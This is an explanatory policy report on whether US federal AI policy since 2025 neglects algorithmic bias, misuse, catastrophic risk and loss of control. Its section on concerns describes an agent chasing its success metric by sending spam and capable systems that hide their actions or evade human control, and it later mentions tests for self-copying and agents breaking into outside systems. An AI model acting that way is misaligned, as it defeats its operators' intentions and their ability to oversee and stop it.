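# The Debate over Whether US Policy Neglects AI Bias, Misuse and Catastrophic Risk

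## What are the concerns, and how did US policy treat them before 2025?

Since January 2025 the US federal government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of economic growth and a contest with China, and has given less weight to rules against AI's harms. Critics argue that this neglects AI bias against some groups of people, the use of AI to hurt others, and the risk of a disaster. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, warned that leaders who put off preparing may have to act later in haste, without the institutions or mutual trust they would need. Officials answer that missing AI's benefits is the larger danger. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that limits on building AI would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies" in generations. The White House said in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI was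 too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

Before 2025, federal policy did less about these harms than the length of its documents suggests. Whether it neglects them now depends partly on how much it did before.

### The concerns

Algorithmic bias is systematically worse treatment or results for some groups when a computer system makes or informs a decision. In tenant screening, for example, a landlord buys a score for each applicant, which software calculates from criminal, eviction and credit records. If landlords in a city have evicted Black tenants more readily than white tenants who were equally late with the rent, the score reproduces that difference, even though nobody entered the applicants' race. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, distinguishes biases built into institutions and their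 records, statistical errors that often come from unrepresentative samples, and mistakes in how people read a system's output. NIST (2023) holds that all three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, the White House (2023) described fraudsters who use AI-generated voices in phone calls to steal from people, especially the elderly.

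Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the failure of critical infrastructure or worse. The usual example is a model that gives someone with no biology training enough help to make a biological weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily stop them. The worry is mainly about agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is meant to maximise responses to emails and starts sending spam. It pursues its measure of success instead of what its operator wanted. That agent would be easy to switch off. The fear is that people could not readily stop a far more capable system that has access to money or infrastructure and works for long stretches between human checks or hides what it is doing.

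These categories overlap because misuse and loss of control are causes of harm, while catastrophic risk refers to its scale. A terrorist's engineered pathogen counts as both misuse and catastrophe, but a voice-clone fraud counts only as misuse. Bias differs for policy purposes because it arises in ordinary transactions, such as loans, leases and job applications, that civil-rights statutes governed long before anyone used AI to make the decisions.

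"AI safety" can refer to any of these concerns, and this ambiguity has had political consequences. NIST defines a safe system narrowly, as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and lists fairness as a separate quality. Politicians use the term more loosely. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship on race and gender. Kraus acknowledges that the term sometimes covers misinformation and diversity policy, and suspects that this association has made the Trump administration wary of all talk of AI risk, including the risk from pathogens.

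The main parties to the dispute are these:

- White House officials under President Trump want fast development and wide adoption, and count most early regulation as a cost.
- Free-market think tanks, such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, supply much of the argument against early rules.
- AI companies build the models and lobby over the rules, and disagree among themselves about which rules they could accept.
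- Civil-rights groups, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, care most about bias in hiring, housing, credit and policing.
- Catastrophic-risk groups, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, want government to test or restrain the most capable models.

### The tools of federal policy

Federal action on AI takes several legal forms that differ greatly in whom they bind and how easily a new government can drop them.

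| Tool | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone within its terms | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private firms only where a statute gives the president that power | Any later president |
| Agency guidance | A department or regulator | Nobody directly; it tells people how the agency reads existing law | The same agency |
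| Procurement rule | The White House budget office and the buying agencies | Agencies, and firms that choose to sell to them | The same offices, unless a statute requires the rule |
| Voluntary standard | A technical body such as NIST | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | The same body |

Agencies can also write regulations, which bind private parties as a statute does. A statute must authorize them, and the agency must normally publish a proposal and take public comment first.

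### What was in place by the end of 2024

The oldest part of this policy dates from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). NIST spent 18 months on it, took about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and released the AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm that wants software to rank job applicants would first decide who is responsible for the tool (govern), then work out whom it affects and how it could go wrong (map), test it for those failures (measure), and fix, monitor or abandon it (manage). NIST left the thresholds for acceptable error and unfairness to human judgement in each setting.

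In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight public promises at the White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers including biological and cyber risks. They would protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, from theft. They would also share information about risks, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, prioritize research on bias and privacy, and build AI for problems such as cancer. The central promise was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*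 (2023) that many AI companies were already doing this. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It is 36 pages long in the Federal Register and covers subjects from weapons to workplace surveillance (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Executive orders usually direct federal officials. This one also put duties directly on private companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order*.

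Those duties concerned dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The 2023 order therefore covered misuse, catastrophic risk and loss of control. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, including any on whether a model could copy itself.

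Until Commerce set other criteria, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to train a model that reached the general threshold.

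Biden's executive order used stronger language on civil rights but relied on weaker tools, mostly guidance. It declared that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that disadvantages people already denied equal opportunity. It required the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to explain how tenant screening can violate the Fair Housing Act. Because presidents largely cannot command independent regulators, Biden only "encouraged" the financial and housing-finance regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias.

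The strongest protections against bias applied to the government's own systems. Biden told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would notify the people affected, have a human reconsider adverse decisions, and check for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The budget office also had to make agencies' AI contracts consistent with these practices, which extended them to suppliers.

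Two days after the order, the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that would do the technical work. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards for testing them. The institute was also meant to address bias, and the White House said it would write technical guidance for regulators on topics including "identifying and mitigating against harmful algorithmic discrimination". By October 2024, it had a consortium of about 280 members, had signed testing agreements with two leading developers and had tested one new model before its release, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

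### How much of this bound anyone

The new legally binding duty for private AI developers was to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it was compelling developers to hand over safety test results. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed standing rules in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The rules were still a proposal one year after the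 executive order was issued.

The burden was light by the bureau's own estimates. In the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said the computing threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three full-time employees. The requirement probably applied to any company at all only because it covered planned models as well as finished ones. Commerce reported in October 2024 that companies had disclosed red-team results, but the order set no standard that a model had to meet and gave nobody the power to delay a release.

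A count from 2024 understates how many companies the duty might eventually have covered. The bureau expected more companies to cross the threshold as training runs grew, although it could also have raised the threshold to keep the number down.

The 2023 promises were even less enforceable. No binding US rules required companies to follow through, as Transformer pointed out in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but this may be unfair because they could score only what companies disclosed publicly, and companies have some reason to keep their defences secret. The AI Safety Institute also tested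 models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Biden's executive order added little binding law on bias for private firms, but binding law already existed. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applied to a landlord's or lender's software before the order, and they still applied after Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). A president can still change how hard agencies enforce such statutes and what guidance they issue. Catastrophic risk had no comparable body of law. Both houses of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, Kraus notes, but they enacted no general law on the safety of advanced models, so any president could end the order's reporting duty.

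## What has the federal government dropped, weakened or kept since January 2025?

An administration can repeal one AI rule and write another in the same month, so judging whether it neglects a harm requires some measure of priority. A government shows how much priority it gives a harm through the legal duties it imposes, the money it spends, the staff it keeps, the findings it publishes and the aims its leaders declare. Any of these can mislead. A duty may apply to almost nobody, as the reporting duty in Biden's order did, and declaring an aim requires no sacrifice. Duties and spending deserve more weight than declarations because a government has to give something up to provide them.

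By these measures, the critics are mostly right about bias and right that advanced models face no standing federal rules. They are wrong if they mean the government stopped looking for dangerous capabilities. It has tested many more models than it had by late 2024, but the office that does the testing is small and unstable, and the White House has restricted what it may publish.

### Legal duties

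Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the instruction for officials to collect training plans and red-team results from developers, and removed the order that the Commerce Department's proposed rules on quarterly reports were meant to implement. The reporting duty was light, but it let officials learn about a dangerous model even if the developer did not want to tell them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so a president could restore the duty with another order.

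Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It makes it US policy to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but places no duties on companies. It also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias", which means political slant and has little to do with whether a tenant-screening score treats Black applicants fairly.

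Order 14179 required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite the rules for agencies' own use of AI, and the president's advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan. Because Trump ordered a review instead of cancelling everything at once, much of the earlier policy survived in altered form.

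In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's rules for federal agencies' use of AI with a memorandum, M-25-21, that kept their basic design. Biden's rules had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. The memorandum combines them into one category, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

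An agency that wants software to help decide disability claims, for example, must test the software before relying on it and write an assessment of its likely effects, including those on civil rights. It must then train the staff who use it, monitor how it performs and, where appropriate, give claimants a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless their own chief AI officer grants a waiver.

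These duties protect people from the government's mistakes more directly than anything in Biden's order protected them from mistakes by private companies. But they are weaker than the rules they replaced. The budget office removed the specific requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and its list of minimum practices no longer includes notifying people whom a system has harmed. The remaining duties may last, because Congress directed the budget office in statutes of 2020 and 2022 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.

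Congress also placed new duties on private parties through the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to run a system for victims to request removal. Platforms must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforces these platform rules.

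The act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, is hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington ignores AI misuse altogether. But it covers only the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, not the companies whose models produce them. It also doesn't address voice-clone fraud, cyberattacks or help with weapons.

The strongest use of legal power over an advanced model came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called this "a significant new application" of export-control powers. Anthropic's users lost access. By 1 July the department was preparing to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

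Biden's order gave no official the power to hold back a release, so here an administration that campaigns against AI rules went further than its predecessor. But it acted case by case, and a company could not have looked up in advance what its model had to pass. A group of senators made that complaint in an August letter, saying that evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The White House had offered Congress its own legislative framework in March 2026, but it binds nobody until Congress turns it into law.

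### Stated aims and the AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, the action plan that Trump had ordered. It lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. Most concern growth. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centres, encourage open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), train workers, help American firms sell AI to allies, and find regulations to repeal. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has kept the framework itself, which is still listed on the 30 September 2026 version of its *Super intelligence* page.

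The plan gives misuse and catastrophic risk more attention than its title suggests. The White House wrote that frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and told the institute at NIST to test for those dangers with the developers. The plan is strictest about biology and makes no comparable demand of AI developers. Because someone who wants to build a pathogen may need to order synthetic DNA, the White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. It wanted this requirement enforced, rather than relying on suppliers' assurances.

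On loss of control, America's AI Action Plan acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of control and resistance to attack. It also called for agencies to prepare for AI incidents and share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

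The plan brought no money of its own and depends on existing agencies to carry it out. Much of the work on incidents belongs with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to find out which capabilities the agency lost with those staff. The cuts leave fewer people to do what the White House asked for, and in June 2026 Trump gave CISA a further role in testing advanced models. However, cuts to general cybersecurity staff do not show a decision to neglect AI.

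Later statements put growth and rivalry first even more plainly. The White House's site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race and adds, "We intend to win it." The site highlights three of Trump's many orders on AI, one each on AI for science, permits for data centres, and exports. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems in a series of incidents, Trump again defended a hands-off policy and dismissed warnings of doom (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

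Critics can make their case most easily on this measure, but it is also the worst predictor of what the administration does, because the administration had stopped the distribution of two models three months earlier.

### The testing institute

The AI Safety Institute is the best test of the charge because its money, staff and publications are all partly visible. Revoking Biden's order did not close it, but in February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The targets were staff still on probation, usually in their first year, and they included most of the institute's staff because it was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, judged the institute "effectively done for".

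The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute open, though its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and others have left since. The reported plan to cut 500 jobs that month covered all of NIST, not just the institute. Advocates reacted as if the institute were being eliminated. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said that eliminating it would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, called the cuts "a gift to China".

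In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been justified for too long as national security, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the institute's standards were voluntary, and it had no power to regulate or censor anyone. At his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and asked for "light-touch" standards that the rest of the world would follow, which was close to the institute's existing purpose.

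The institute's work changed along with its name. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government, test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and assess foreign systems. Its new remit left out bias, which had been part of the original one. NIST also tasks it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an odd duty for a body whose value depends on neutral measurement. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented its focus areas to an advisory committee, according to slides from NIST (2026). Three were about adoption at home, adoption abroad and competition with China, and two were about secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

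Dropping the word "safety" from an institute's name is little evidence by itself that a government has abandoned work on catastrophic risk. Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation. Few people accuse Britain of abandoning catastrophic risk, mainly because it still funds that work.

#### Money and testing

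The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), although most of the companies that build the leading models are American. The gap is older than the Trump administration. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to set up the institute in 2024, and that Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it in January 2026, along with $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement.

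Trump did not cut the institute's headline budget, which Congress kept small under both presidents. Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank with close ties to Trump, says the budget is inadequate. But the comparison with Britain leaves out spending by other American agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which now helps run classified tests of models' cyber abilities under the June 2026 order. That spending may be large, but the public cannot check it.

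The institute has done a fair amount with so little money. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. As of October 2024, it had tested one new model before release, so most of this work must have taken place under Trump, even if some models were evaluated several times. In May 2026 it also signed agreements for pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

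This is the best evidence against the charge of neglect, but developers take part voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the American regime for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes". The agreements don't change that, because CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous but cannot stop the release.

#### Leadership and publication

The institute changed leaders three times in 2026. In April Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, took over and lost the job after four days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Others attributed the dismissal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and left in July. Khanna (2026),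 the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Fall had resigned, but cited press reports that the White House had forced the departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the institute as well, and in November it still had no permanent head.

At about the same time, the government reportedly cut back what it published about AI testing. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the new executive order. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could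 help an attacker, and officials might reasonably want to decide what to classify before publishing more.

Democrats and safety groups objected, and so did Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible. In his letter, he argued on competitive grounds, saying that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that outside researchers build on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

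The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong. On NIST's website there are several items from after the June order:

- assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai
- a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI
- recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models
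- a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what its users can do, open for comment until February 2027

Some of this is useful to anyone worried about misuse. For example, the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the model assessments on that list all cover Chinese systems, even though the agreements give CAISI early access to American ones. Results for American models matter most to people in the United States, who mostly use those models.

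CAISI may have dropped even some of its reporting on Chinese models. The White House told it in the Action Plan to study how far those models repeat the Communist Party's positions and, as appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna complained in August that CAISI's recent evaluations no longer included such findings. If he is right, the restrictions have deprived the administration of findings it requested, which looks more like disorder than a settled policy of neglect.

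#### Closer to the White House

In autumn 2026 the institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and had announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. The Associated Press then reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

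Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The Commerce Department made this easier to imagine in August, when it rewrote its scientific integrity policy. The new version drops an explicit ban on political interference and commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The dispute is mainly about census and economic statistics, but the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) points out that the department also oversees NIST.

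ABC News also reported that other people think being close to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because a small laboratory inside a standards agency can produce excellent reports that no decision-maker reads, and people far more powerful than CAISI made the decision to restrict two models in June. If those people consulted CAISI's scientists before acting, its tests might start to affect model releases.

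So far the experience is discouraging. The institute has lost at least one director and some of its publications because of White House involvement, and its budget in November was still $10 million. Its closeness to the White House would be easier to defend if the law protected the director from dismissal or required the institute to publish a minimum amount. For now, the institute may gain influence if it pleases the White House, but the public can't tell whether it pleased the White House by being right.

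### The position in 2024 and 2026

| Concern | Position at the end of 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias in private decisions | Civil-rights statutes applied; Biden's order called for guidance on hiring, housing and credit | The same statutes apply; the order is gone and CAISSI no longer works on bias |
| Algorithmic bias in federal systems | Agencies had to check for discrimination, with notice and human review where appropriate | Testing, impact assessments and appeals remain for high-impact AI; the specific discrimination check does not |
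| Misuse: intimate images | No general federal crime of publishing AI-generated intimate fakes | The Take It Down Act makes it a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove images |
| Misuse: cyberattacks and weapons | Developers had to report test results; voluntary testing had just begun | No standing duty to report; voluntary testing is much wider, with less published about American models |
| Catastrophic risk | The reporting duty covered weapons and cyber capabilities; no official had power under Biden's order to delay a release | No general statute; Commerce has once used export controls to restrict models |
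| Loss of control | The reporting duty covered models able to evade human control | No reporting duty; the Action Plan calls for research, and NIST offers voluntary guidance on incidents |

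## Why do officials and their allies say opportunity should come first?

Officials defend the changes since January 2025 as a deliberate choice of priorities. Vice President Vance gave the fullest account of it in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). On 11 February, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and use it to create jobs for American workers.

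Critics such as Kraus quote Vance's remark that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but the end of his speech is milder. He described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". This claim about priorities is harder to refute than a denial of risk. It is also harder to turn into policy, because it does not specify how much safety work is enough.

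Four other people have done most to develop the case. David Sacks is a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until 2026, and Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The others are Senator Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute. Between them and Vance they offer four arguments: delay has victims, existing law already covers AI's harms, large companies use rules to shut out rivals, and officials use safety as a cover for policing speech. (They also say that rules would help China catch up, which is a separate dispute.)

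Only the argument about delay counts against every AI rule, since every rule takes someone time to follow. Even then, delay is a drawback to weigh rather than a reason to have no rules. The other three arguments count against particular kinds of rule, and someone could accept all three and still want the government to test advanced models.

### Delay has victims

Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 1,000 lives a year, and a licensing rule delays it for two years. Two thousand people die whom the tool would have saved, but nobody can identify them, so no family complains to the regulator. If the regulator instead approves the tool early and it kills ten patients, their families know whom to blame. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious, even when caution causes more deaths than it prevents.

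Vance said that AI would make doctors and nurses better at treating disease. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation deterred people from taking risks. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, Cruz mentioned higher living standards, less paperwork and more independence for disabled people as benefits of AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, delivered to a House subcommittee in May 2025, listed slower growth, worse health and lost chances to learn among the drawbacks of the AI bills then before state legislatures.

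The argument for putting opportunity first holds only if AI's benefits are large, the rules would meaningfully delay them, and the delay would do more harm than the rules prevent.

Few safety advocates dispute that the benefits could be large. Kraus, who thinks governments are neglecting AI's risks, accepts that optimism about AI could help spread its benefits around the world. But the measurements supporters cite are weaker than their claim. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The number of users shows that people find the product worth their time. The productivity figure is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from what satisfied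 customers told the seller, with no comparison group. None of the officials estimated how many patients would be harmed or how much income would be lost under a particular rule.

Supporters have even less evidence that rules cause long delays. To support his claim that AI regulation would reduce growth, Thierer cites two papers on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. The papers bear on how much growth is at stake, but they do not show how much of it a disclosure rule would prevent. He also points out that the digital economy produced over $4 trillion of gross output in 2022 and supported 8.9 million jobs, and he credits the light rules that Congress chose for the internet in the 1990s. Those figures measure the industry's size, and estimating how much the light rules contributed to it would require a comparison.

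Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed virtually all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas, and blamed heavy regulation for Europe's lack of large technology companies. He also cited a European Commission report which found that European firms receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American firms receive, and said the report attributed this gap to regulation.

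This comparison is suggestive at best. Shale has nothing to do with software rules, and the American population has grown much faster than Europe's since 1993. The timing also weakens the comparison. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets. The EU's AI Act had been law for less than a year when Cruz spoke, and most of its requirements had not yet taken effect. Europe had older and stricter rules on data, and investors may have stayed away because they expected more rules. But European startups also face smaller pools of risk capital and a market divided by language, and Cruz's figures cannot separate these causes.

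Vance's narrower point about the GDPR is more convincing. He said that small firms face endless legal costs under it or risk huge fines, and that some block European users. Kraus puts the largest GDPR penalties at $1.3 billion. When a firm withdraws a service, people lose something immediately, and that loss is clear without a theory of economic growth. The example shows that a rule can delay or remove benefits, but not how often this happens, because Vance did not say how many firms had blocked European users.

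American investment has grown much faster than Vance expected. He told the Paris summit that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that America's four largest AI companies alone planned to spend nearly that much in 2026. Light regulation may have helped, but ChatGPT gained much of its large audience while Biden's executive order was in force, so it is hard to argue that its light reporting duty was holding the industry back.

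#### Trust and adoption

Safety advocates reply that some rules help people benefit from AI sooner, and Kratsios agrees to a surprising extent. He told the same summit in New Delhi that the "critical bottleneck" for AI is adoption, and that two things limit adoption in the United States. One is a lack of trust, and he said that building trust requires "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" that protect the public. The other is legal uncertainty. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs to know what evidence the regulator will accept and who is liable for a missed tumour. Until it knows, the hospital may wait, so a clear rule gets the software into use sooner.

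Kratsios therefore favours rules for particular sectors and uses. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in January 2026 that he had told a House subcommittee he could see sector-specific AI regulation being viable and necessary. His speech in India did not estimate how much distrust reduces adoption, or cite a study that does. Both the claim that trust speeds adoption and the claim that rules slow it rest on little measurement. Still, an official who believes that trust speeds adoption has to accept that some safeguards may not delay it.

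Kratsios warned that AI must not become like nuclear power, a source of abundance that people abandoned out of fear. He is right that this did harm, since countries burned coal and gas that reactors could have replaced. But a good deal of the fear followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If one bad accident can set a technology back by decades, a person who cares mainly about AI's benefits has a strong reason to prevent one.

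A government without standing rules can also cause delays. Anthropic's customers faced them in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models. A published test might have taken longer or cost more than this improvised restriction, but Anthropic could have prepared for it.

The example of the diagnostic tool still holds despite these points. Requiring every developer to get a licence before release could cause deaths by delaying such tools, and the people who propose it should estimate how many. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report test results, which need not delay any release. It also doesn't settle how to weigh a probable delay against a small chance of catastrophe, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

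### Existing law already applies

Thierer calls his approach "permissionless innovation". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as leaving people free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, prepared for a September 2025 House hearing, he contrasted an American habit of trying first with a European habit of regulating first, which he said treats inventors as "guilty until proven innocent".

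Supporters of this approach argue partly that legislators who write rules early have to guess which uses will cause trouble, and that their definitions may not fit the products that arrive two years later. They say courts and enforcement agencies can wait for an actual injury and decide who should have prevented it. The approach also depends on existing law being broad enough to cover those injuries. Cruz said, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." Thierer points to bans on unfair and deceptive practices, civil-rights statutes, product recall powers, liability for defective products and the ordinary law of negligence. He also cites an April 2023 joint statement in which the heads of four enforcement agencies under Biden said their existing powers covered automated systems.

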